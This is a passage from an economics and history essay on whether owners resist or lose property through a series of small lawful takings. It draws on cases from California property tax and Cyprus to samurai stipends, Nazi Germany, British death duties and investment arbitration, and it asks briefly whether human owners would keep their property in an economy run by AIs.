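Property tax is closer to the teacher's levy because people pay it every year on something they own. Most American homeowners pay it with one or two large cheques a year. But about half of those with mortgages have tax escrow, where the mortgage company collects the tax monthly, along with the loan payment and insurance, and passes it on.

Cabral and Hoxby (2012), in *The Hated Property Tax*, looked up how much property tax 2,000 Ohio homeowners had paid, then asked the homeowners for the amount. About half replied. Those with escrow guessed less accurately, with errors that had a standard deviation of $2,215, compared with $781 for the others, but their guesses were not lower on average.

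Voters can lose from misjudging their taxes even if they don't underestimate them. In Cabral and Hoxby's model, an agenda setter chooses which tax rate to put to a referendum. The less voters know about what they pay, the closer she can get to the rate she wants.

To measure this effect, Cabral and Hoxby needed places that had more escrow for reasons unrelated to local politics. They compared places by which banks had branches there, because banks with large national businesses in collecting mortgage payments can add escrow cheaply. They counted only banks that did most of their business in other states. Where the share of mortgage holders with escrow was 10 percentage points higher, the yearly property tax was higher by 0.3 per cent of a home's value. The national average tax was 1.15 per cent. (The abstract says that escrow lowers tax rates, but this seems to be a slip, because every estimate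 in the paper shows an increase.) School test scores were no better in these places, so the extra money does not seem to have bought better schools.

If an owner had to sell part of her house each year to pay the tax, an increase from 1.15 to 1.45 per cent would leave her with half the house after 47 years instead of 60. But the true effect of escrow may be smaller. A direct comparison of places with more and less escrow, allowing for the same local differences, gives an estimate less than a tenth as large. Cabral and Hoxby attribute much of the difference between the estimates to poor data, because the Census Bureau had used other households' answers to fill in 57 per cent of the responses about escrow. That explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to be confident in a correction this large.

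They also found that states with more escrow had fewer types of laws limiting property tax. An escrow share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 0.76 fewer types of limit, compared with an average of 2.76 per state. This comes closer to measuring resistance than the toll or supermarket evidence does, but it compares only a few dozen states.

In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Sausgruber and Tyran, which Cabral and Hoxby describe, people earned money by trading, then voted on whether to tax trades and share out the revenue. Among inexperienced voters, 90 per cent supported proposals that left them worse off when the tax was indirect, but 90 per cent opposed such proposals when it was direct. Some people learned from repeated votes, but outside the laboratory those votes would be years apart.

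### California's property tax revolt

The best-known revolt against property tax took place in California. House prices rose quickly there in the 1970s, and assessors raised the taxable value of homes to match. If the tax rate was 2 per cent and a home's assessed value rose from $40,000 to $80,000 in seven years, the yearly bill would double from $800 to $1,600, although nobody had voted to raise the rate. Counties usually reassessed each home only every few years, so a gradual rise in prices could cause a sudden jump in the owner's bill.

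Howard Jarvis, an appliance manufacturer, proposed the limit on property taxes that became Proposition 13. Cabral and Hoxby report that Jarvis and his wife collected tens of thousands of signatures to get it on the ballot. Nearly two-thirds of voters approved it in June 1978. The measure capped the tax at 1 per cent of a home's value, returned assessments to their 1975 level, and limited increases in a home's assessed value to 2 per cent a year until the owner sold it. If the home in the example was worth $60,000 in 1975, its bill would have fallen from $1,600 to about $640, less than it was at the start of the seven years.

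Many of the homeowners had grown much richer on paper, so they were not resisting a loss of wealth. The owner in the example gained $40,000 and had to pay an extra $800 a year. National polls suggest that homeowners objected only partly because they had to pay the tax in cash and could not spend the gain without selling their homes. When pollsters asked people why the property tax was "not a good tax", no more than 15 per cent chose the answer about taxing paper gains, and only 16 per cent chose unfair valuations.

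How people pay a tax may better explain why they resist it. In both 1972 and 2005, about 38 per cent of Americans called the property tax the worst tax, far more than named any other, although people also thought it gave them the best value for money. Cabral and Hoxby suggest that writing a large cheque gives people an occasion to get angry.

But Californians had been paying property tax by cheque for decades, and had voted down limits on the tax in 1968 and 1972. By 1978 their bills were rising faster, and the state government had a surplus of several billion dollars, so voters had less reason to fear that a limit would harm public services. The size and suddenness of the increases probably mattered as well as the tax's visibility.

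Most property tax bills had grown under existing rules, so the revolt did not begin because a bright line was crossed. Proposition 13 created such a line in 1978, and homeowners can now see whether their assessment has risen by more than 2 per cent in a year. The line protects people who stay in their homes better than those who buy another, because a home's assessed value returns to the market price at each sale.

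### The Cyprus deposit levy

In March 2013, the government of Cyprus tried to take money directly from bank accounts. *Nicosia rejects deposit levy* (Wrede, 2013) reports that the European Union had agreed to a rescue of 10 billion euros after nine months of negotiations. In return, Cyprus was to raise another 5.8 billion from depositors by taking 6.75 per cent of deposits up to 100,000 euros and 9.9 per cent of anything above that.

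Under European law, a public guarantee covered savers' first 100,000 euros if a bank failed. The proposed levy arguably left that guarantee intact, because it was formally a tax and no bank had yet failed. But savers could see that the government was about to take money it had told them they could not lose.

Cypriots had only a few days to react. The banks stayed shut to prevent a run, according to Daily Maverick (2013). IBTimes UK's *Cypriot House Of Representatives Rejects Bank-Deposit Tax Plan* reports that the president had agreed to the levy after a warning that the banks would otherwise lose their emergency funding at once. On 19 March, the government changed the bill to exempt savers with up to 20,000 euros. Parliament rejected it the same day, with 36 votes against, 19 abstentions and none in favour, according to DW's *Cyprus rejects savings tax* (2013). A protester outside told Reuters,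 "We are many they are the few" (*CYPRUS*, 2013).

The levy was not especially large. A saver with 30,000 euros would have lost about 2,000. British lenders after 1945 lost the same proportion to inflation roughly every four years.

Six days after the vote, Cyprus and its lenders agreed on a plan that was much harsher but affected fewer people. It spared deposits of up to 100,000 euros. Laiki, the second-largest bank, closed, and its customers lost most of what they held above that limit. At the Bank of Cyprus, the authorities eventually converted 47.5 per cent of the money above the limit into the bank's own shares. Parliament did not vote on these losses, because a law it had passed three days before the agreement let the authorities restructure failing banks.

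The levy, a loss of 6.75 per cent, failed, while the later plan went through with a loss of nearly half. The clearest difference is that the levy applied to deposits below 100,000 euros, which the later plan spared. Size can't explain the outcome, and neither can visibility or suddenness, since both plans were public and quick.

However, the later plan also affected fewer voters, and Daily Maverick notes that many Russians kept their money in Cyprus. By then the banks had been closed for more than a week, which made another refusal more frightening. Cyprus is therefore good evidence that people may resist a modest taking when it breaks a promise, but it does not prove that they would have accepted the levy if no promise had been made.

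The line also left the larger depositors without allies, because the small savers, once safe, had little reason to protest on anyone else's behalf. Similarly, in Diermeier and Fong's model, three voters protect one another and let the richest lose everything.

### California's billionaires

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. About 52 per cent voted against it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*. The tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, around 250 people according to Dolan and Iyer's *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*.

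These owners were few, rich and able to talk to one another. Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* reports that around 80 donors gave more than $333 million to the opposing campaign. For months, about two dozen of them or their representatives held a conference call every Tuesday, where they studied polls and pressed one another to give more. Olson had argued that small groups could overcome free riding by bargaining in this way. The campaign also cost them little compared with the tax, about 1 per cent of the roughly $30 billion it would raise according to a Stanford estimate cited by CBS News.

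But 250 people can't win an election alone, so they needed votes from millions who would never have paid the tax. The campaign's advertisements showed emergency workers instead of the billionaires. Its allies included the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the state's largest teachers' union, the California Teachers Association. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. According to the same Stanford study, those who had already left had put $540 billion, or 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the tax's reach. In Weingast's game, Ben stands aside while the ruler takes from Anna, but here voters in Ben's position had a reason to think they would lose too.

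The tax failed even though its main sponsor offered in June to reduce the rate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Newsom's office still called it fundamentally flawed. The Cypriot government's proposal also failed after it was changed to exempt the smallest savers. Both concessions came after opponents had organised, which suggests that a taker who starts too high may not be able to win acceptance by asking for less.

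The same voters approved a different tax on the rich by indefinitely extending an income tax increase on individuals who earn more than $371,000. California introduced the increase as a temporary measure in 2012, and voters had already extended it once, in 2016. Most voters did not pay it, and each vote changed little. The increase is a good example of how a small taking can become permanent, although it taxes income and the people who pay it are still rich.

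But voters do not approve every such tax. In 2022, they rejected an extra 1.75 per cent tax on incomes above $2 million, according to the Star Tribune's *California voters reject tax on rich for more electric cars*. Fewer than 43,000 people would have paid it. Newsom campaigned against that one too, so a popular politician's opposition may matter as much as the design of the tax.

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from introducing new taxes on financial assets. Only another public vote can lift the ban. If the retired teacher lived in California, it would protect her savings from a new state tax, although she gave nothing to the campaign. The billionaires paid for the campaign, much as Olson's theory predicts when a few members of a group have far more at stake than the rest.

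### What helps owners resist

These cases suggest that five conditions make resistance more likely. Owners can see that they are losing something if the payment is visible, and they know when to act if there is a single date. If the taker breaks a clear rule, owners can agree that it has gone too far. An existing organisation can pay for a campaign, and a procedure such as a ballot measure lets people join in with almost no effort. The table compares the cases on four of these conditions and includes two takings from earlier sections.

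| Taking | Visible payment | Single date | Clear rule broken | Public vote that could stop it | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California property tax, 1978 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyprus levy, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyprus deposits above €100,000, 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| California billionaire tax, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| California income tax extension, 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
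| Hungarian private pensions, 2010–11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| British tax threshold freeze | No | No | No | No | No |

Owners do not always resist a taking they can see clearly, and Hungary is the strongest example. The government openly broke an arrangement that members of the pension funds had relied on for over a decade. Nearly all of them still moved to the state system, partly because holding out alone was so risky.

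Public votes stopped two of the three takings that failed, both in California. Cypriot depositors had no vote on the third, a levy on their deposits, but parliament rejected it while protesters stood outside. The extension of the income tax shows that a public vote is not enough to stop a taking, because people who don't pay a tax may be happy to keep it. Proposition 13 had an advantage because many voters were homeowners, who paid the property tax it limited.

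The evidence that resistance needs an existing organisation is weaker. The billionaires created one for the occasion, and Jarvis relied heavily on volunteers and signatures. Hungary's pension funds already had a list of their members and still could not stop the government. An organisation probably helps most when its members have something effective to do.

Seven cases can't establish a general rule, and these aren't a random sample. Historians and journalists write more about tax revolts than about levies that people quietly paid, so the record probably makes resistance look more common than it is.

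A careful taker could avoid most of these conditions. It could withhold a levy from interest payments, collect it monthly, keep the old rules formally in place and never hold a referendum. Cabral and Hoxby conclude that a government bent on expansion will prefer taxes that are indirect, complicated, split into many parts or withheld, and that its voters should want to keep paying taxes in ways they hate. The economist Milton Friedman helped introduce withholding for American income tax during the Second World War. Finkelstein recounts that he later regretted it because he thought hiding the tax had helped the government grow.

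## Have owners lost nearly everything through a series of lawful steps?

Owners have lost nearly everything through measures that were lawful on paper, but mostly to governments that could have taken the property by force. British landowners, who could still vote, go to court and avoid tax in several ways, often stayed rich. The table compares five groups on the same questions.

| Owners | Legal form | Size of steps | Resistance | Force behind the steps | Share lost |
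|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian tribes, 1887–1934 | Division of reservations, sale of the rest | Often most of a reservation at once | Refusals and lawsuits | US Army | 62–65% of their land |
| Japanese samurai, 1869–76 | Cuts, a tax, exchange for bonds | From a few per cent to over 40% | Armed rebellions | A new conscript army | About 60% of their stipends |
| German Jews, 1933–39 | Exit tax, currency controls, capital levy | 20% or more | Mainly emigration | Police, detention, pogroms | Over three-quarters for early emigrants, later almost everything |
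| Hungarian factory owners, 1945–49 | Nationalisation laws | A whole firm at a time, largest first | Little | Secret police, Soviet troops | Almost everything |
| British landed families, 1894–1949 | Death duties | 8% of the largest estates, rising to 80% | The House of Lords, in 1909 | Ordinary courts | From very little to almost everything |

"Lawful" here means only that a government followed its own rules. In Germany after 1933, the government could rewrite those rules whenever it liked.

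### American Indian land

In 1887, American Indian tribes held about 138 million acres, most of it in common. The Dawes Act of that year allowed the federal government to split reservations into private plots, called allotments. Heads of household originally received 160 acres and minors 40, according to *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page from FEMA, the US disaster agency. The government held each plot in trust, normally for 25 years, before the owner received full title and could sell. The government bought the leftover land, which it called surplus, and sold it to settlers.

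By 1934, tribes had 48 million acres left, according to FEMA, or 52 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act*. The National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* puts the loss at more than 86 million acres, which fits the 52 million figure. So tribes lost 62 to 65 per cent of their land in 47 years, or slightly over 2 per cent of what remained each year.

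That average makes the process look much smoother than it was. Suppose a reservation of 1 million acres had 500 families, each with two children. At 240 acres per family, they would receive 120,000 acres, and the government would declare the other 880,000 surplus. The tribe would lose 88 per cent of its land in one step, usually for some payment. The government did this to 118 of 213 reservations over several decades, so a loss that was gradual nationally could be sudden for a particular tribe.

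After that, owners lost land more slowly, plot by plot. Some sold because they needed money, and others were cheated or lost their land over unpaid property taxes.

Tribes resisted allotment, and the government pressed them to accept it. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued because a treaty required three-quarters of the tribe's adult men to consent before the government could take more land. In 1903, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty. Many American Indians were not citizens until 1924, so they could not vote against the politicians responsible. They had also recently faced the army, which killed at least 150 Lakota people at Wounded Knee three years after the Dawes Act.

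According to a history excerpted in Perlego's *Dawes Act*, many supporters of the Act hoped that private titles would protect American Indians from losing more land, while others wanted to speed up the loss. Congress ended allotment in 1934, when tribes still held about a third of the land they had owned in 1887.

Over a longer period, the loss was close to total. In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared the earliest documented lands of tribes in the contiguous United States with their lands today. The total has fallen by 98.9 per cent if land shared by several tribes is counted once for each tribe, and by 93.9 per cent if it is counted only once. Of the tribes in the historical records, 42.1 per cent have no federally or state-recognised land. These figures are rough because the researchers credited a tribe with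 a whole county if it had held any part of it, but they think gaps in the records still make the historical total too low overall.

But most of that longer loss came before 1887, through war, forced removal and treaties that tribes often signed under threat. Such conquest is a hard case for anyone who expects AIs to respect human property. Guive Assadi, who does expect this, discusses British settlers in Tasmania in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.

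### Samurai stipends

Japan's samurai were much closer to the retired teacher's position. They made up 5 or 6 per cent of a population of about 30 million, and many lived on hereditary stipends, paid in rice by the lord of their domain. Stipends took up more than half of a typical domain's spending, according to Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*. The government that replaced the shogun in 1868 wanted that money for other things and ended the stipends within about eight years.

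1. From 1869, it ordered the domains to cut stipends. By August 1871, the total had fallen by 38 per cent, or 44 per cent leaving out the lords' own income.
2. In December 1873, it introduced a tax on stipends, from 0.2 per cent on the smallest to 35 per cent on the largest. The average was about 10 per cent.
3. In the same month, it offered samurai with smaller stipends a voluntary exchange. They could give up the stipend for six times its yearly value, half in cash and half in bonds. It extended the offer to everyone in 1874, and about 95,000 accepted before it closed in 1875.
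4. In September 1875, it began paying the remaining stipends in money instead of rice, when the price of rice was rising.
5. In August 1876, it made the exchange compulsory. About 310,000 people received bonds worth between 5 and 14 years of their stipend.

Nakamura estimates that by 1878, after inflation, the income from all these bonds and payments was worth about 35 per cent of the stipends of 1869. Most samurai could no longer live on it. The largest group's bonds paid an average of 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day, while a labourer earned 24 sen a day. Many samurai who had taken the voluntary exchange spent the money on living costs almost at once.

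The loss was therefore severe, but it was near-total only for some of those who had fought on the losing side. The shogun's retainers lost 82 per cent of their stipends in less than two years.

The government was more generous to people who could cause trouble. In 1869 it set each lord's personal income at a tenth of his domain's revenue, which was often more than he had been living on. The lords were best placed to lead resistance, and this gave them less reason to do so. The government also treated the domains' creditors unequally. It let domains repay farmers who had paid their taxes in advance, because it feared an armed revolt. Foreign lenders negotiated and recovered about 86 per cent in cash. Domestic moneylenders lost about 80 per cent on average, and several of the big Osaka houses went bankrupt.

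Some former samurai rebelled in Saga in 1874, in Kumamoto, Fukuoka and Hagi in 1876, and on a much larger scale in Kagoshima in 1877. Samurai Archives' *Meiji period* attributes the rebellions mostly to the loss of samurai privileges. The new army, which relied on conscripts, defeated them all.

However, the size of the financial loss does not explain the largest rebellion well. Most bonds issued in Kagoshima belonged to a special class worth ten years' stipend. They paid 10 per cent interest, which equalled the old stipend, so many samurai there would have lost little or no income in the final step. But they had lost their special status and their monopoly on military service, and their leader, Saigo Takamori, had quarrelled with the government over whether to invade Korea.

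Others welcomed the change. *The Samurai Disestablished* describes Abei Iwane, a former samurai who wrote angry letters to his governor in 1874 because officials would not let him give up his stipend. Abei thought that anyone who took an unearned income, even for a day, deprived the country of a day's labour. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the samurai in his area wanted to give up their stipends, but even a few people like Abei make it harder for a group of rentiers to present a united front.

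In the summer of 1872, the government also considered a finance ministry proposal to cut stipends by a fifteenth every year until nothing remained. This would have fitted the theory of small steps almost perfectly, but the government never adopted it. Nor did it carry out a harsher plan from that spring, which would have cut stipends by 42 per cent and exchanged the rest for bonds. Instead, it took the stipends in a few large steps and paid some compensation.

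### Jewish property in Germany

The Nazis took Jewish property in Germany as part of a persecution that ended in mass murder, but much of the taking was bureaucratic, and it began with a law they had inherited. In 1931, an earlier government had introduced a 25 per cent "flight tax" on the wealth of rich emigrants to stop money from leaving the country during a financial crisis. The Nazis lowered the threshold from about $80,000 to $20,000, according to JTA's contemporary news report *Nazis Exacted 70000000 Flight Tax in 4 Years*.

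Currency controls took still more. After paying the flight tax, an emigrant had to leave the remaining money in a blocked account, and the authorities converted only part of it into foreign currency. Ritschl (2019), in *Financial Destruction*, estimated that they converted 80 per cent in 1934 but only 10 per cent in 1937. After the 25 per cent flight tax, an emigrant who started with 100 marks would therefore have kept 60 in 1934 and 7.50 in 1937.

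| Year | Converted into foreign currency | Lost by emigrating |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 80% | 40% |
| 1935 | 35% | 74% |
| 1936 | 19% | 86% |
| 1937 | 10% | 92.5% |

Ritschl's figures probably understate the loss, because Ritschl assumes that officials treated Jewish emigrants no worse than other people with blocked accounts. Later emigrants kept even less. JTA's *Nazi Restrictions Special Taxes Strip Jews of Wealth* reported that a person with 50,000 marks might take 3.5 per cent of it out of the country, and a person with 500,000 marks about 0.2 per cent.

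Jews who stayed faced fewer special taxes at first, though they lost jobs, customers and businesses. In April 1938, the government made those who owned more than 5,000 marks register all their assets. After the pogrom of November 1938, it imposed a 20 per cent levy on them. The Jewish Museum Berlin notes that the levy was due in four instalments, two to three months apart. In October 1939, the government added a fifth instalment, which brought the total to 25 per cent. Other decrees forced Jews to sell businesses and valuables cheaply, and a decree of November 1941 confiscated whatever emigrants and deported people had left behind.

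Ritschl estimates that the state collected at most about 70 per cent of the wealth registered in 1938. The owners had to live on some of the rest, and German buyers gained much of it by paying far less than the property was worth.

More than two-thirds of Germany's Jewish community was still in the country at the end of 1938, and historians have long debated why. If they stayed because the danger grew too gradually for them to notice, this would be an example of a shifting baseline. Buggle, Mayer and colleagues studied the question in *The Refugee's Dilemma*, using a list of Jewish residents that the German Federal Archives had compiled from over a thousand sources. For each person, they identified probable acquaintances, people of about the same age who were born in the same town but now lived in another city. They checked whether a person became more likely to emigrate after these acquaintances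 had emigrated or been detained by the police.

Both made emigration more likely, so people were learning about the danger from each other and acting on it. Buggle and colleagues concluded that more people stayed in Germany because of barriers in the countries of refuge than because they underestimated the threat. They estimated that emigration would have been 12 to 20 per cent higher if those countries had let refugees work after the Nuremberg Laws of 1935. They had no data on individual wealth, so they could not measure how many people stayed because of the taxes on leaving.

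Early on, many people did believe that the regime would not last. *State Tax Office*, on the German website Zukunft heisst erinnern, also notes that waves of emigration followed the harshest measures, which suggests that sudden steps provoked a stronger reaction. But emigrants needed visas, and few countries were granting them by the end of the 1930s, so even people who understood exactly what was happening could be unable to leave.

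Jews in Germany could not have stopped the measures either. They were less than 1 per cent of the population, and the police and Nazi organisations could detain anyone without a warrant. After November 1938, the authorities often released prisoners only if they agreed to sell their belongings and emigrate. The government had considered a special levy on Jews as early as 1936 but shelved it, possibly for fear of retaliation abroad. If so, foreign governments had more influence than the owners over how quickly the government acted.

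### Hungarian factories

Rákosi later boasted about the stages of nationalisation, which began when the state took over the coal mines in 1946. It then took over the management of the largest heavy-industry companies. In late 1947 it took the big banks and their shares in industry. In March 1948 it took firms with more than 100 workers, and in December 1949 firms with more than 10.

The falling threshold divided the owners. In 1947, someone with a factory of 50 workers could tell himself that the government only wanted banks and big businesses. He might even have hoped to win some of their customers. He kept his factory through 1948, but by the end of 1949 the state had taken it, and the owners of larger factories had nothing left to help him with.

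An individual owner lost nothing for several years and then lost the entire firm, without the compensation that the nationalisation laws had promised. These steps were gradual only for industry as a whole, as with the allotment of reservations. They resemble the case Weingast describes, in which a ruler robs one citizen while the other looks on.

The timing followed the party's growing control of the state. After losing the 1945 election, the communists could hardly have taken every factory at once through parliament, even with the secret police and Soviet troops behind them, but by the spring of 1948 they no longer needed anyone's consent.

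### British estates and death duties

British governments had nothing of this kind behind their taxes on landed estates. In 1894, a Liberal government introduced a new estate duty, payable when an owner died, with a top rate of 8 per cent on estates worth more than £1 million. Parliament raised the top rate to 15 per cent in 1910, 40 per cent in 1919, 50 per cent in 1930 and 80 per cent in 1949.

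An estate worth £3 million that passed to an heir in 1905, 1925 and 1950 would have paid 8, 40 and 80 per cent in tax. Ignoring growth and income, the family would have kept about £330,000, or 11 per cent. This is equivalent to losing nearly 5 per cent a year for 45 years, slightly more than the teacher's four losses combined.

Each increase was easy to put up with because few owners had to pay it soon. If an estate changes hands every 30 years, a rise of 10 percentage points costs the family an average of a third of 1 per cent of its value a year. An owner in good health could also expect a different government to change the rate before he died.

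Landowners made one serious stand in 1909, when the House of Lords, where they were very strong, rejected a budget that raised death duties and introduced new taxes on land values. The government won two general elections the following year, with help from smaller parties, and in 1911 Parliament took away the Lords' power to block money bills. Landowners were no longer a veto player, and within eight years the top rate of estate duty had more than doubled.

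But owners had many ways to pay less. Gifts were exempt from the duty if the owner lived for a set period after making them, which was five years under the 1946 rules. From 1949, farmland was taxed at only 55 per cent of the normal rate. If the £3 million estate had been entirely farmland, the last payment would have been 44 per cent instead of 80, and the family would have kept about 31 per cent instead of 11. Families with good lawyers and reasonable luck could keep much more.

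Death duties also arrived when many estates were already in trouble. Cheap grain from America had cut the price of wheat by more than half between the early 1870s and 1894, and rents had fallen too. Owners demolished more than a thousand English country houses in the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how many they would have kept without the duties.

### Did industry outgrow the landowners?

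People who doubt that owning capital would protect humans in an AI economy often point to these landowners. Aristocracies entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power. Within two centuries, they were a minor force in the richest countries, including those that had no political revolution. The skeptics argue that this happened mainly because new kinds of capital outgrew land, and that taxes were secondary.

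Landowners were slow to move into the new capital. A family that understood farms did not necessarily understand steel mills, and land had always been the safer investment. Buying a little of everything would not have helped either, because much of the growth came from firms that did not yet exist, or that started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits. The retired teacher might have the same difficulty, because an index fund would give her a share of today's large companies but not of a company that AIs start next year with borrowed money.

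Landowners also could not charge the newcomers the full value of the land they rented. Suppose a field produces a surplus of £50 a year. Everyone knows roughly what it yields, so the landlord can charge a farmer nearly the whole £50. A mill on the same site would earn £500, but the landlord doesn't know this, and the mill owner could rent from a neighbouring landlord instead, so the landlord settles for £60. The mill owner keeps the other £440 and uses it to build another mill.

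Fast growth increases this leakage. Suppose the economy's wealth doubles ten times, and each time half of the new wealth goes to newcomers and half to existing owners in proportion to what they have. The original owners' share falls from 100 per cent to about 6 per cent. They would need to capture all the new wealth to keep their old share, which no group of owners has managed.

Shareholders may own a company without controlling it. Managers know far more about the company than scattered shareholders do, and the gap would be wider if the managers were AIs that worked faster than people could follow. Humans might therefore lose control before they lost ownership.

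An obvious objection is that the aristocrats' heirs are still very rich. In the example of ten doublings, the original owners end up 58 times richer even though their share collapses. The Grosvenor family, headed by the Duke of Westminster, still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in central London, and its fortune was worth around £9 billion when the sixth duke died in 2016. Most of it was in trusts, which generally pay a charge of up to 6 per cent every ten years instead of 40 per cent at each death. Even descendants who own only a family house in the country have medicine and travel that no eighteenth-century lord could buy.

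This reply has a weakness, because rich dukes are easier to notice than the descendants of landowners who lost their fortunes. England and Scotland had only about 320 peers in 1707, but many more families lived on rents. In the 1870s, around 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. A fair test would trace all their heirs and count how many could live on inherited wealth today. It should include younger sons and daughters, since estates usually passed whole to the eldest son. Outside Britain, land reform and revolution ruined many noble families rather than leaving them to be peacefully outgrown.

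On balance, the British case supports the claim that owners can lose their dominance without losing their property. The teacher might be happy with this relative disempowerment if it made her 58 times richer. But owners whose share of the economy shrinks may then lose political protection too. Agriculture's share of British national income had fallen from about a fifth in 1850 to well under a tenth by 1900, before the Lords lost their veto and before death duties became heavy. That order of events fits the idea, but this is one country's history, and other things changed in those decades, above all the number of people who could vote.

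### Where small steps mattered

How much gradualness contributed depends partly on whether the taker could have taken everything at once. By 1938, the German government clearly could have. It spread its measures out because of foreign opinion, administrative disorder and its own changing aims, and the owners could not have stopped its decrees. The United States could also have divided the reservations faster against the tribes' will. Spreading allotment over decades may have done more to limit opposition in Congress, where some members would probably have voted against an open seizure, than to limit resistance from the tribes.

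Japan's new government probably could not have abolished samurai stipends in 1869, because it depended on samurai from a few friendly domains to fight for it. It introduced conscription in 1873 and made the exchange of stipends for bonds compulsory in 1876. By then, the voluntary exchange had reduced the number of people on stipends by a third. The Hungarian communists similarly had to wait until they controlled parliament. In both countries, taking property in stages gave the government time to become strong enough to act without the owners' consent.

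The samurai case differs from the theory that owners never resist because no single step is worth a fight. Samurai did fight, but they lost to an army that had not existed when the cuts began. The size of each cut mattered less than the decline in the government's need for samurai, which an owner who watched only the cuts would have missed.

None of the five cases shows peaceful, lawful and individually small steps taking almost everything from a whole class of owners. Britain is the best example of small steps that worked without unusual force, and Hungary's pension funds in 2010–11 are a possible second. British owners put up with 55 years of increases after losing one big fight, but Parliament left so many exceptions that the increases did not take nearly everything from most of them.

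### The series that stopped

These five cases are famous because so many people lost so much, and often because the losses came with war or persecution. They are therefore a poor guide to how often small takings add up to the loss of nearly everything. They may also make force seem more important than it is, because quiet losses attract less attention.

Suppose 100 governments each begin a series of 50 small takings, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of provoking enough resistance to end the series. Only about 8 series would reach the last step. If historians remembered all 8 as expropriation but only one in ten of the other 92, they would know of about 17 series. Nearly half of those would have run to the end, compared with about 8 per cent of all 100.

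When a series of small losses stops, people usually call it something else, such as a failed reform or an old tax. Britain repealed the land-value taxes of the 1909 budget in 1920. It later cut the top rate of tax at death from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, and for more than three decades from 1992 it exempted most farmland. Someone extrapolating in 1949 from the rise in death-tax rates since 1894 could have predicted the end of inherited wealth.

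Sweden came close to doing this deliberately. In the mid-1970s, the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares every year, worth 20 per cent of their profits, to funds controlled by the unions. A company that earned 10 per cent a year on its capital would issue new shares worth 2 per cent of that capital each year. Existing shareholders could have kept all their shares, but the funds would have owned about half the company after 35 years.

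Swedish business owners could make the same calculation. Meidner had published both the plan and the arithmetic, so nobody had to guess whether more steps would follow. In October 1983, tens of thousands of people marched against the plan in Stockholm. The government introduced a much weaker version in 1984, in which the funds bought shares with money from a tax, and a new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election.

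Following every country that tried one kind of measure would give a better estimate of how often these series end with owners losing nearly everything. Annual taxes on net wealth are a good candidate because they are the closest match to the teacher's levy. Twelve countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had one in 1990. By 2017, eight of them had abolished it, often because it raised little and owners could move their money abroad. None of the twelve had used it to take nearly everything from the people who paid it.

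## Can the law count the steps together?

A court that judges each step by itself can't stop incremental expropriation, because every step is lawful. The retired teacher could challenge her levy, then the freeze in her tax threshold, and lose both times. To help her, a court would have to compare what she owns now with what she owned at the start and treat the difference as one taking. Investment treaties, American takings law, and constitutional and human-rights limits on taxation each allow this to some extent.

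### Creeping expropriation

In an investment treaty, states promise to protect each other's investors, and most such treaties let an investor take the state to arbitration. The state cannot defend itself by showing that it followed its own laws. BIICL's *Tax-related measures in investor-state arbitration* explains that in tax disputes, for example, arbitrators decide whether a tax breaches the treaty, not whether officials applied domestic law correctly.

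Lawyers use the term "creeping expropriation" for a series of acts by a state that, over time, together amount to a taking of property. In *Generation Ukraine v. Ukraine*, a case at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, the tribunal defined it as a form of indirect expropriation and quoted an earlier award on owners who lose their property "gradually and by small steps".

The claimant was an American company that wanted to build an office block in Kyiv. It complained of a long list of obstacles, from a neighbour's sewage line to the city's failure to issue amended leases. It claimed $9.4 billion, almost the size of the Ukrainian government's annual budget according to Kyiv Post's *Arbitrators rule in favor of Ukrainian government*. The tribunal rejected every claim, and the company had to pay Ukraine $365,000.

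One problem was the baseline, because the company argued as if it already had a right to the profits of a finished building, although construction had not begun. The tribunal held that an investor must show what the investment consisted of at a particular time and how later acts eroded it. This requirement would also keep the baseline from shifting, because the investor has to measure her losses from what she originally had.

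The company had also never asked a Ukrainian court to correct the city's failures. It had no formal duty to do so, but the tribunal doubted that bad administration could amount to expropriation if the investor made no reasonable effort to have it corrected. This reasoning could hurt an owner who leaves each small loss unchallenged because a lawsuit would cost more than the loss.

Another ICSID tribunal limited that objection in *Siemens v. Argentina*, because the measures came from the highest levels of government rather than minor officials. Siemens had a contract to provide Argentina with a system for identity cards and immigration control. Argentina suspended the two main parts of the project, reopened the contract and finally terminated it by decree. The tribunal compared the last step in a creeping expropriation to the straw that breaks the camel's back. It held that each step must do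 some harm, but may be insignificant and lawful by itself.

Suppose a state adopts a series of measures that each take 10 per cent of an investment's remaining value, and a tribunal treats a total loss of 90 per cent or more as expropriation. (Real tribunals have no fixed percentage.) After 21 measures, the investment has about 11 per cent of its original value left, and the investor has no claim for expropriation under this rule. The 22nd measure takes only about 1 per cent of the original value, less than any measure before it, but it brings the total loss above 90 per cent and makes the state liable for the whole series.

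The Siemens tribunal relied on Article 15 of the articles on state responsibility, drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Article 15 covers composite acts, meaning series of actions that are wrongful when taken together. The breach occurs at the act that, added to the earlier ones, is enough to make the series wrongful. The breach then extends back to the first act, as long as the obligation already bound the state then. If the treaty took effect after the tenth of the 22 measures, the breach would start with the eleventh, though a tribunal could still use the first ten as evidence.

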